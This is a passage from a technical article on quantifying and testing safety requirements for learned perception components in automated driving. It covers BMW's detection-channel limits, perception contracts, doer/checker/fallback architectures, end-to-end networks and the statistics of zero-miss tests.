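They assume the car meets this scenario every 500 metres, or 80 times an hour at 40 km/h. The limit is therefore 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in 125 hours. The estimate is deliberately cautious because it counts every approach with 14 missed frames as a crash, even though two separate gaps of nine frames would be harmless.

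Crowded scenes account for 89% of the result because the sample of crowded frames was small, even though the detector missed a smaller share of them. If 1,479 crowded frames had shown the same miss rate, the limit per approach would have been almost nine times lower with the same detector. However, the method used for the margin is unreliable for 3 misses in 67 frames. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit near 15% instead of 11%, which raises the result to about 1.6 × 10⁻³, or 16 times the published figure.

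Salay and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independent frames suits typical cars but not unusual ones, which the detector would probably miss in every frame. If 1 in 1,000 stopped cars were unusual in this way, the probability per approach would be at least 10⁻³, however well the detector performed on the others. The example also assumes that the detector correctly estimates the position and speed of every car it detects, so a complete case would need further patterns for errors in those estimates.

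### Keeping detection distance continuous

Salay and colleagues define failure as a count of missed frames. BMW's engineers instead describe each channel with a safety performance variable, a random variable that measures how far a component departs from its specified behaviour. For the partly blocked lane, Werling and colleagues use the distance at which a channel first reports the nearest corner of the stopped vehicle with its position and speed within set error ranges. This distance covers missed detections, position errors and speed errors. The later analysis conservatively assumes the largest error within those ranges.

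They deliberately keep the distance continuous because a pass/fail threshold, like a simple fault tree, would count every late detection as a complete miss. The following table shows what this ignores at 54 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking as above. The car needs 23.6 metres to stop, so a threshold at that distance would treat every row as a collision at full speed:

| Distance at which the car requests braking | Collision speed | Share of full collision energy |
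|---|---|---|
| 23 m | 10 km/h | 4% |
| 20 m | 25 km/h | 22% |
| 15 m | 39 km/h | 53% |
| 10 m | 50 km/h | 84% |
| 7.5 m or less | 54 km/h | 100% |

A fixed threshold also does not account for the car's speed. At 30 km/h, a detection at 12 metres prevents the collision but would fail a threshold of 23.6 metres. Lowering the threshold to 15 metres would not solve this, because a detection at 16 metres would then pass even though a car travelling at 54 km/h would still hit the stopped vehicle at 37 km/h.

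For detections that do occur, Werling and colleagues fit a formula to test-track results:

$$\log(\text{detection distance}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 |x_2| + \beta_3 x_3 + \varepsilon$$

Here $x_1$ is the stopped vehicle's sideways offset, $x_2$ its angle and $x_3$ the car's speed. The coefficients $\beta$ come from the data, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained variation. The probability of a complete miss is estimated separately, because a formula fitted to successful detections gives little information about vehicles that the channel never detects.

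A continuous variable gives a more accurate estimate of risk, but it is awkward in a contract with a sensor supplier, who needs to know whether a product passes. One solution is to set several limits, such as first detection at less than 23 metres in at most 1 of 500 encounters, at less than 15 metres in at most 1 of 2,000, and no detection at all in at most 1 of 10,000. The car maker would have to confirm by simulation that any sensor within these limits keeps the scenario within its risk budget.

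### Perception contracts

Another approach is to start from the controller and work out which errors it can tolerate. The result is a perception contract, which specifies, for each true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, the estimates that perception may produce. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives two conditions for a contract:

- **Conformance:** the contract covers everything that the real perception module produces, at least in a stated part of the environment.
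- **Safety:** the system stays within a defined set of safe states when the controller receives estimates that the contract permits.

For the partly blocked lane, a contract might require the reported distance to be at most 1 metre more than the true distance whenever the stopped vehicle is 5 to 40 metres away. Engineers could then prove that a controller with a 1-metre margin always stops in time. The proof would assume that the neural network meets the contract, without analysing the network itself, and engineers would check that assumption by testing.

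*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) applies this method to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its algorithm uses data and the safety requirement to refine a contract until the contract describes the conditions in which the vehicle can complete the task safely. The algorithm can also find conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

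A neural network will occasionally violate any contract strict enough to be useful. Watson, Alur and colleagues point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) that contracts cannot quantify how safe the system is when this happens. Engineers can count every violation as a failure and limit the probability of violations, but this overstates the risk in the same way as a pass/fail threshold, because a single bad estimate rarely causes a collision.

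### Calculating the effect of perception errors

Probabilistic verification estimates the risk when perception is often wrong. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies it to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

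They replaced the camera and the network with a table of errors, measured on 11,108 images. For the aircraft's heading, which they divided into three classes, the table is:

| True class | Network reports class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network is right in 70% of images, but its accuracy differs greatly between class 1 and class 2. In the model, the aircraft starts in some true state, and the table gives the probability of each estimate of that state. The controller steers according to the estimate, which determines the next state, and the cycle repeats. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far. To derive a requirement, engineers could vary the entries in the table and see which errors the system tolerates.

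The model represents the network only by its error rates, so the network's size does not matter. But those rates are estimates. The 0% in the table comes from 2,101 images, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculate confidence intervals for the final result.

They assume that the test images are independent samples from unchanging conditions. The model also draws a new error at every step, so it has the same weakness as the frame calculation above. According to the table, the network mistakes class 2 for class 0 five times in a row with a probability of 0.8%. If glare lasting through all five images causes the error, the probability could be close to 38%.

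Watson and colleagues reduce this problem by using a separate table for each environmental condition. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A single table built from equal numbers of both would show about 73%, which is wrong for either condition. Their method calculates the risk for a sequence of conditions, such as a bright stretch followed by a dark one, and can bound the risk even when the order is unknown. It can also find which starting positions keep the failure probability within a given maximum. Errors that persist for some other reason, such as a dirty lens, would still need their own table.

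### Detecting other aircraft

Collision avoidance between aircraft shows how the consequences of a missed detection depend on its timing. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, studied a camera that looks for other aircraft and a controller that climbs or descends to avoid them. They define a risk function $\rho(s, \varepsilon)$, the expected future cost of making perception error $\varepsilon$ in state $s$. If designers do not yet know how often the detector will err, they can use the average of the worst outcomes instead. The importance of accurate perception in a given state is then:

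$$w(s) = \max_{\varepsilon}\,\rho(s,\varepsilon) - \rho(s,0)$$

This is the difference between the worst possible error and no error. It is small when the other aircraft is already too close to avoid a collision, and largest when there is just enough time to avoid it. The same applies to the partly blocked lane. At 54 km/h, missing the stopped vehicle at 5 metres changes nothing, and missing it at 80 metres does no harm if the car detects it soon afterwards. A detector's average accuracy over all distances is therefore a poor measure of safety.

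Corso and colleagues used the risk function to generate more training images for states in which errors matter most, and to penalise risky errors more heavily during training. They then simulated 1,000 encounters that would each end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft took action, with the aircraft coming within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally of each other. The new training images alone reduced the number of near mid-air collisions by 33% compared with a conventionally trained detector. The penalty alone helped only slightly, and both together gave a reduction of 37%.

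This choice of training data gives a useful improvement, but a small one compared with the factor of 10 or 100 by which detectors often fall short of their requirements. The simulated aircraft flew in straight lines, and the method assumes that the detector keeps no memory of earlier images, which excludes most tracking software. Corso and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee safety and that the resulting systems need further testing.

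Several of the same researchers went on to derive requirements for the detector. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, describe it by its horizontal field of view and by a detection probability that falls with distance $r$:

$$P_{\text{detect}}(r) = y_0\left(1 - \frac{r}{x_0}\right) \quad \text{for } 200 < r < 1000 \text{ metres}$$

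Outside this range, they assume the detector makes no detections. With $y_0 = 1$ and $x_0 = 2000$, for example, it has a 75% probability of detecting another aircraft at 500 metres. They chose the line so that the real networks always performed at least as well. In 200 simulated encounters, the simplified detectors caused more near collisions than the real networks, as intended.

They then searched for every combination of $x_0$, $y_0$ and field of view that keeps the probability of a near collision below a limit. Simulating 10,000 encounters for each of 3,528 combinations takes about 35 million simulations. Their faster method uses the results of similar combinations and concentrates on combinations whose safety is uncertain or likely. They accept a combination only with at least 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

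The demonstration allowed near collisions in up to 30% of encounters, far too many for real use. Showing that a combination meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 simulated encounters without a near collision, unless the method could also use results from neighbouring combinations. But this form of requirement is practical because it gives designers a range of acceptable detectors instead of a single specification. For example, a supplier whose camera has a narrow field of view can check whether detecting aircraft at a greater distance makes up for it.

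## Placing the safety burden on a monitor or fallback

A learned component that falls short of its requirement can still be part of a safe car if another component catches most of its dangerous mistakes. In the doer/checker/fallback structure, the doer, usually a complex learned component, proposes a path for the next few seconds. A simpler checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, a fallback brings the car to a safe state, for example by stopping in its lane. The hope is that only the checker and the fallback will need strong evidence, and that engineers can retrain the doer without collecting that evidence again.

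Werling and colleagues write that BMW's production system strongly resembles this structure. The doer is the comfort channel, which drives smoothly using combined data from all the sensors. The camera, radar and lidar channels each calculate their own safety constraint, such as the minimum distance to a stopped vehicle. If the car violates at least two constraints, it switches to a fallback path.

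Designs differ in whether the fallback has its own monitor. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a channel-wise version, in which one monitor checks both the doer and the fallback, and a layer-wise version, in which each has its own. A single monitor is cheaper, but a fault that makes it accept every path removes the protection from both. In either version, if no acceptable path remains, the car carries out a stop that it stored in advance, which succeeds only with a certain probability in the model. Drago and colleagues class the monitors as complex components, which can fail in arbitrary ways, and only the part that selects between the paths as simple.

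### How often an unsafe path gets through

The rate at which the car follows unsafe paths is:

$$\lambda_{\text{unsafe}} = \lambda_{\text{doer}} \times P(\text{checker accepts} \mid \text{path is unsafe})$$

If the doer proposes an unsafe path once every 1,000 hours (10⁻³ per hour) and the checker misses 1 in 10,000 unsafe paths, the car follows an unsafe path once every ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

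The second factor is the share of unsafe paths that the checker misses, which has little to do with its overall accuracy. If the doer proposes ten paths per second, of which one every 1,000 hours is unsafe, a checker that accepts everything misses every unsafe path but is wrong about only 1 path in 36 million.

Unsafe paths tend to come from situations that are hard to perceive, and these may be hard for the checker too. If both components use the same camera, low sun can hide a stopped vehicle from both. Suppose that 1% of unsafe paths result from sensor input that also blinds the checker, and that it misses 1 in 10,000 of the others:

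$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 10^{-4} \approx 10^{-2}$$

The car now follows an unsafe path 10⁻⁵ times per hour, 100 times as often as before, although the checker is just as good in all other situations.

The same effect is a good reason for BMW to take no credit for its comfort channel. This channel relies on the same sensors as the vote between the three sensor channels, so a trailer that two of them miss may well be missing from the combined data too. The vote misses 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of stopped vehicles. If the comfort channel avoided 99% of all stopped vehicles by itself, multiplying the two failure probabilities would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, well within the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but that calculation assumes that the two fail independently.

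Splitting the task between doer and checker does not automatically reduce the amount of testing. Engineers need about 30 million hours without an unsafe path to show directly, with 95% confidence, that the rate of unsafe paths is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing that the doer's rate is below 10⁻³ per hour takes only 3,000 hours if it proposes no unsafe path. But to show that the checker misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 unsafe paths, they need about 30,000 such paths without a miss. If the doer produces one every 1,000 hours, collecting that many would take 30 million hours, the same as the direct test.

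The split saves testing only if engineers can obtain unsafe paths more quickly, for example from simulation, or can prove part of the checker correct. They could also alter safe paths to lead into an obstacle. This tests the checker's geometry thoroughly, but a path bent towards a clearly visible vehicle provides no evidence of how the checker performs in low sun.

### Needless interventions and failed fallbacks

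A checker that rejects a safe path can make the car brake hard for no reason, and the vehicle behind may hit it. The fallback can also fail after a correct rejection. The following invented figures assume that every unsafe path the checker accepts leads to a collision:

| Cause of collision | Calculation | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts an unsafe path | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
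| Fallback fails after a correct rejection | 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Needless intervention leads to a collision | 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Missed unsafe paths cause only 5% of these collisions. If engineers made the checker stricter, halving its misses but doubling its needless interventions, they would prevent 5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour but add 10⁻⁶. Even the table's rate of 10⁻² needless interventions per hour is hard to achieve, because at ten checks per second the checker may wrongly reject only 1 safe path in 3.6 million. BMW's separate requirement on needless braking stops engineers from improving one figure at the expense of the other.

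Needless interventions are also hard to count. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat the checker as a classifier that either allows a path or intervenes. When it allows a path, later recordings usually show whether that was right. When it intervenes, a safe outcome does not show that the intervention was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how other road users might have reacted. If logs record that the checker erred but not whether it wrongly allowed a path or wrongly intervened, claims based on them can be dangerously optimistic.

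Some conditions that trigger the fallback also impair it. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a car detects that its steering control has failed and tries to brake to a stop. If a slippery road contributed to the failure, it also lengthens the braking distance, and the car may still crash.

The last fallback usually has no checker, because there is nothing left to switch to. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), a simulated car can first continue its last planned manoeuvre if a new path fails verification. As a last resort, it makes an emergency stop that no component verifies. The car avoided collisions in handcrafted scenarios even when one component gave unsafe commands. But a real emergency stop can be dangerous, for example when a truck is following closely, so the calculation should include the stop's probability of failure.

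How often a car uses its fallback determines what kind of requirement the fallback needs. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a learned planner with a fallback layer that engineers tested in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers supervising. The fallback layer had control for about 7.9% of the driving time. A fallback this active is effectively a second driver and needs a limit on dangerous failures per hour of operation. If it failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours of its own driving, it would add 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour to the car's overall rate.

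*SafetyNet* also missed some of the planner's failures, partly because the fallback layer did not limit how close the car could come to lane boundaries. A checker misses every unsafe path when its rules do not cover the hazard.

### When one network does all the driving

NVIDIA describes end-to-end driving as using a unified model that takes in sensor data and produces the vehicle's path. Such a model need not report stopped vehicles at any point. If it doesn't, engineers have no detections to check against a limit such as "miss at most 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ of stopped vehicles", and they cannot measure detection distance or position error.

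Developers accept this to get better driving. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company's earlier modular design was much easier to debug, but that writing human values into code proved very difficult (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

One response is to set requirements only for the whole driving function. The hazard analysis still works, because the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the partly blocked lane applies to the car and not to its perception. Tesla's *Article 39* argues at this level. It supports an application to exempt Full Self-Driving (Supervised) from parts of a UN regulation on driver assistance, which Tesla considers incompatible with a network that learns from human driving. Tesla reports:

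- 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features
- no collisions due to the system's performance in 793,000 miles in eight European countries
- no safety-critical events in over 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities

These numbers are large for a driver-assistance system but small for Level 3. Even if the scenario tests were independent and representative, 230,000 tests without an event would show only that the event rate is below 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per test, 26 times BMW's limit for a single scenario. The European mileage shows a collision rate below about one per 264,000 miles. An attentive driver also supervises the system, so the collision rates describe the car and driver together. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use the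 system in easier conditions.

Simulation could supply millions more encounters, but an end-to-end network needs simulated camera images instead of a list of objects. The safety case must then show that the network makes errors as often on synthetic images as on real ones. The robotaxi operator Waymo generates synthetic camera and lidar data for this purpose. Yet Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that no amount of simulation can replicate the situations its cars encounter when driving by themselves.

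Another response is to make the network produce intermediate outputs. Waymo trains its model end to end, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout, which Waymo uses to validate its driving. Engineers can measure how often the object list omits a stopped vehicle. However, the parts of the model also exchange learned embeddings, which are numerical representations with no fixed meaning, so the planned path may not depend on the object list. The model could list a stopped vehicle and still drive into it, or steer around one that it has not listed. Engineers would have to test how closely the list and the path agree in dangerous encounters before using the list's miss rate as a limit on failures.

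NVIDIA's *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers* (June 2026) recommends models that output a reasoning trace alongside each path, so that developers can inspect decisions for certification. Such a trace may help developers find the cause of a mistake, but a failure rate is hard to derive from it. A sentence such as "slowing for a stopped vehicle" contains no position to compare with a requirement, and the network could output it alongside a path that doesn't slow the vehicle.

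The end-to-end driving system from the British company Wayve produces a safety map of the traffic situation and identifies safe paths. Nissan, a Wayve customer, is not yet fully comfortable with this approach. Its technology chief said it was difficult to see how the system makes decisions, according to Shirouzu in *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*.

Many developers add a system that checks the driving plan before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. In a design by NVIDIA (2025), the car follows the end-to-end network's plan only if that plan passes a set of safety checks, and otherwise uses a plan from a conventional modular system. The new Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA software with a similar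 pair of systems.

Shirouzu reports that Wayve's engineers object that nobody can write rules for very unusual situations, where pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle". For example, a rule against crossing a solid line could stop a car from steering around a fallen load. The objection is weaker for basic rules such as keeping a safe distance from any object ahead.

In Waymo's design, the checking layer is itself AI-based, so it needs the same kinds of evidence as any other learned component. It may also share errors with the driving model. In Waymo's 2025 description, one decoder generates both the paths and signals for validating them. If the checking layer relies on those signals, a decoder error could produce an unsafe path and also help it pass the check. A safety case would need to explain how much the checking layer relies on those signals, but neither of Waymo's two articles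 does.

### When a checker reduces the evidence needed

A checker saves the most work when it needs no perception. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that could suddenly steer so hard that the driver cannot correct it. A steering limiter prevents this without using a camera, so engineers need no evidence about the learned lane detector for this hazard. The driver still has to correct smaller steering errors, so the limiter covers much less of the risk at Level 3, where the driver is not supervising the steering.

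In other cases, the checker needs perception but has an easier task than the doer. The University of Illinois' *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that object detectors usually both find an object and classify it. To prevent a collision in the partly blocked lane, a checker only has to find the object, because the car must avoid it whether it is a trailer or a truck.

*Certified Control* (2021) makes the checker's task easier still by requiring the main controller to provide evidence that its actions are safe. To continue ahead, the controller must give the checker a set of lidar points as evidence that there is no obstacle. The checker verifies this evidence rather than interpreting the whole scene, but it still depends on the lidar. The method also assumes that engineers can make a logical safety case for the controller's design, which is difficult for an end-to-end network.

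Checking the network itself avoids the need for a second perception system. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet, a network used for aircraft taxiing, that indicate whether its output for an image is likely to be correct. They then calculated the aircraft's risk using the network's error rates on only the images that passed. This helps if the network is more accurate on those images, which engineers can measure. But the rules are applied to the network's response to the same image, so they may not detect that the camera failed to capture a marking.

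For the partly blocked lane, BMW's structure mostly moves the problem to the checker's perception. The distance checks and the voter are simple, but the camera, radar and lidar channels that supply them are neural networks. Each of these channels may still miss at most 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ of stopped vehicles. BMW does not have to demonstrate that the comfort channel plans safe paths in this scenario, and it can change that channel without retesting the other three. The same would be true of an end-to-end network with a separate checker. Engineers could again assign a limit to the checker's perception component, and the developer would have to test the component against that limit.

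## Testing a component against its requirement

In BMW's illustrative example, the camera channel may miss at most 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ of stopped vehicles. No test can establish the exact miss probability, so engineers test whether it is below the limit, with a stated level of confidence. The simplest test allows no misses at all. A channel that misses each vehicle independently with probability $p$ gets through $n$ encounters without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. Engineers choose $n$ so that a channel exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

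$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a component completes about 3/p encounters without a failure, where p is its limit on the probability of failure per encounter, the test shows with 95% confidence that it meets that limit. The camera channel needs about 7,300 encounters, and the whole perception system, with its limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, needs about 6 million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

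A single miss makes the test much longer:

| Misses in the test | Encounters needed for 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Encounters needed for 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,300 | 6.0 million |
| 1 | 11,600 | 9.5 million |
| 2 | 15,400 | 12.6 million |
| 5 | 25,600 | 21.0 million |
| 10 | 41,400 | 33.9 million |

Engineers have to choose a row before they start the test. If they plan for 7,300 encounters, see one miss and extend the test to 11,600, a channel exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

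The zero-miss test also rejects many good components. A channel that misses half as many vehicles as its limit allows would pass this test only 22% of the time, compared with 77% for the longest test in the table, which allows ten misses. To pass the zero-miss test 95% of the time, a channel would need a miss rate almost 60 times lower than its limit, so choosing a short test saves testing only if the component is far better than required.

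At one encounter every 50 hours, 7,300 encounters would take 365,000 hours of driving, so BMW's engineers re-enact the scenario on a test track. In their 1,000 re-enactments, the three channels missed 0, 1 and 2 vehicles. The 95% upper limits on their miss probabilities are 0.30%, 0.47% and 0.63%, which are 7 to 15 times the miss probability allowed for one channel. The channel with no misses would need another 6,300 encounters without a miss to show that it meets the requirement.

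### Why BMW quotes two million trials

Werling and colleagues write that a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ requires about 2 million trials without a failure, a third of the number above. They use the same Bayesian estimate as for the three channels, (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). This is the mean of the posterior distribution from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. After about 2 million trials without a failure, this mean meets the limit, but there is still a 37% probability that the true value is above it. Reducing that probability to 5% takes 6 million trials without a failure, as in the simple test.

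The right number depends on the claim. The mean is the probability that the system fails in the next encounter, so it is the right one for calculating expected harm. But it does not support a claim that the failure probability is below the limit with 95% confidence. A safety case should make clear which claim is meant, since readers could easily confuse the two.

The same choice arises when a requirement limits failures per hour. In another of the paper's examples, a lane-estimation component runs for 2,000 hours without a failure. The Bayesian mean failure rate is one in 2,000 hours, but the 95% upper limit is three times as high, or one in about 670 hours.

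### Faults in the test data

The formulas assume that the test encounters are a fair sample of the encounters in use. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives three conditions for test data: developers must not have used the data to build the component, the data must represent the conditions of use, and the labels must be correct.

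Unrepresentative test data can make a component appear to meet the limit when it does not. Suppose that a channel misses 2 in 10,000 stopped vehicles by day and 20 in 10,000 at night. If 10% of the test encounters are at night, the average miss rate is 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, just within the limit. If 30% of the encounters in use are at night, the rate is 7.4 × 10⁻⁴, which exceeds the limit.

BMW's engineers address this by drawing the conditions for each test-track run at random from a distribution fitted to fleet data. The conditions are the stopped vehicle's type, position and angle, and the car's speed. In their example, 72% of the stopped vehicles are cars and 28% are trucks. The test is therefore representative only for the conditions that the fleet recorded. If the track has ten obstacle vehicles, 1,000 runs still include only ten paint colours and ten sets of rear lights.

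Counting consecutive frames as independent encounters makes a test look much larger than it is. At ten frames per second, 7,300 frames are 12 minutes of video. With 50 frames per approach, they contain only 146 approaches. If the detector finds the vehicle in all of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss probability per approach is 2%, about 50 times the channel's limit.

Wrong labels matter more as limits become stricter. Suppose that annotators overlook 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles, mostly dark trailers at night, and that the detector misses the same ones. The test counts none of these misses, although they alone exceed twice the limit. On a test track, engineers know where the vehicle is without relying on annotators.

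Developers can also spoil a test by using it repeatedly. If they retrain the network on the vehicles it missed and run the same test again, it may pass without having improved on any other vehicle. Choosing among versions has a similar effect. If ten versions are exactly at the limit and miss vehicles independently of one another, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes a zero-miss test. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the development team's access to the validation data.

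A retrained network is a new component, and it may miss vehicles that the old one detected. Engineers can test it by replaying recorded sensor data instead of driving again, provided that its developers have not seen the recordings. The old version's results can count as prior evidence for the new one to an extent that depends on how similar the two versions are.

Data scientists usually check these conditions, but safety engineers write the safety case, often with different tools. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) describes a framework that lets data scientists use Python notebooks to produce evidence for the safety case, for example on test data quality.

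### Including label errors and use outside the intended scope

According to Kläs and colleagues, perfect test data would often be unreasonably expensive, so they estimate the size of each flaw in the data and subtract it from the permitted failure probability. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs in Germany. It may overlook a stop sign without giving a warning in at most 0.2% of images, and the test must show this with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149 without giving a warning.

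The full calculation also includes wrong labels, use outside the intended scope and two kinds of runtime monitoring:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} \le (p_{\text{test}} + p_{\text{label}})(1 - p_{\text{out}} - d_{\text{miss}}) + p_{\text{out}}(1 - d_{\text{out}})$$

Here $p_{\text{test}}$ is the test's upper limit on the miss probability, $p_{\text{label}}$ is the share of wrong labels, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share of use outside the scope, for example when the car has crossed into France. $d_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of misses that a monitor flags, and $d_{\text{out}}$ is the share of out-of-scope use that the car detects. The formula is conservative because it treats every wrong label as hiding a dangerous miss and the component as always failing outside its scope.

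In the example, 0.05% of use is out of scope. A monitor flags 85 of about 200 misses, which gives a lower limit of 30% for $d_{\text{miss}}$. The car's GPS position reveals about half of the out-of-scope use. Each row of the table adds one factor to those above it:

| Factors included | Highest permitted $p_{\text{test}}$ with perfect labels | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
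| Use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Monitor that flags misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

In the first row, the wrong labels reduce the misses allowed in the test from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. Monitoring then recovers part of the loss.

Kläs and colleagues give no credit to detectors that compare new images with the training data and flag unfamiliar ones. To measure how often such a detector works, engineers would need a representative sample of everything outside the scope, and nobody can collect one. They still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence. They give credit to the GPS check because engineers can estimate from fleet data how often cars cross the border.

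This method is more informative than a statement that the labels are good, but it also shows how hard a strict limit is to verify. A label error rate of 0.1% and out-of-scope use of 0.05% each exceed BMW's entire limit for a channel, 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. With either, no test result would meet the limit unless monitoring reduced the deduction. A monitor's success rate is hard to measure if the component rarely fails. To collect 200 misses from a channel at its limit, engineers would need about 490,000 encounters.

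### Testing each situation separately

An average miss rate can hide a serious weakness in one kind of weather. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain, at night", and keeps a separate record of the component's performance in each. The method is intended for components running in shadow mode, which process real sensor data without controlling the car.

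Each component has a contract with two parts. The assumptions give the probability of each situation, and the guarantees describe how reliably the component works in it. Both use Subjective Logic, a form of probability calculation that states uncertainty separately. After $r$ successes and $f$ failures in a situation, the guarantee consists of three numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+f+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{f}{r+f+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+f+2}$$

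With no earlier evidence, the method divides the uncertainty equally between success and failure. The estimated probability of success is then $(r+1)/(r+f+2)$, which is BMW's Bayesian mean applied to successes.

The car may not know exactly which situation it is in. The update rule therefore divides each observation among the situations in proportion to their probabilities $P_i$:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + P_i \ \text{ after a success}, \qquad f_i \leftarrow f_i + P_i \ \text{ after a failure}$$

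For example, if the component fails when the car estimates an 80% chance that it is raining, the method adds 0.8 failures to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. To get an overall figure, it weights the guarantees by how often each situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates but remained less certain for rare situations. However, the current situation was always known, so this experiment did not test how observations are divided among situations.

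They then applied the method to a neural network, YOLOv12, that they had trained to detect objects in BDD100K, a public dataset of driving images. They measured recall, the share of people in the images that the network detects:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
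| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 does not reflect the result in fog, where the network detected only 5 of 22 people. Herd and colleagues classify this as a case where recall appears adequate but uncertainty is high, so engineers should collect more data. Their own estimate of 0.25 contradicts that classification. The exact 95% confidence interval for 5 of 22 is 0.08 to 0.45, so even its upper end is far below 0.65. If the true recall in fog were 0.65, the network would detect five or fewer of 22 people in only about one in 16,000 samples. Even if this result was picked as the worst of 15 combinations of weather and time of day, the chance of one this low would be only about 1 in 1,000.

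The calculation treats the 22 people as independent, although some may appear in the same image. If they amounted to eight independent cases, with two detected, the probability would still be 2.5%. The sample is too small to show how poorly the detector performs in fog at dawn or dusk, but it indicates a weakness. The sensible response is to improve the detector or exclude these conditions, and to collect more data to measure the problem.

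Even such a rare weakness can put a component over a strict limit. The 17 people missed in fog are 0.2% of all misses here, but they are 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ of all people in the images. If a BMW channel had the same weakness equally often, misses in fog at dawn or dusk alone would put it almost 70% over its limit. The recall figures do not measure safety, because they include distant and mostly hidden people and count single images instead of encounters.

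### Errors in assigning the situation

The method is sensitive to mislabeled weather when one situation has much less data than another. If 1% of the people in the clear-day data, about 42, are wrongly recorded under fog at dawn or dusk, and the detector found about 28 of them, the estimated detection rate for fog doubles from 0.25 to 0.51. The uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030, because the method's formula counts the misplaced observations as evidence. Herd and colleagues concluded from a similar experiment that such errors do not lead to overconfident results, but this calculation suggests that they can when a situation has little data.

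The update rule can cause the same error even when no label is wrong. If the car assigns a 1% probability to fog on clear days, each clear-day observation adds 0.01 observations to the record for fog. Engineers could avoid this by using only observations in which the situation is nearly certain, or by checking the weather in the recordings afterwards.

When a situation has few observations, the estimate also depends on the prior. Changing the assumed success probability from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the estimate for fog from 0.22 to 0.28 but hardly changes the estimate for clear days. The dataset contained one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. For that situation, the method estimates recall at 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, and the 0.33 comes entirely from the prior.

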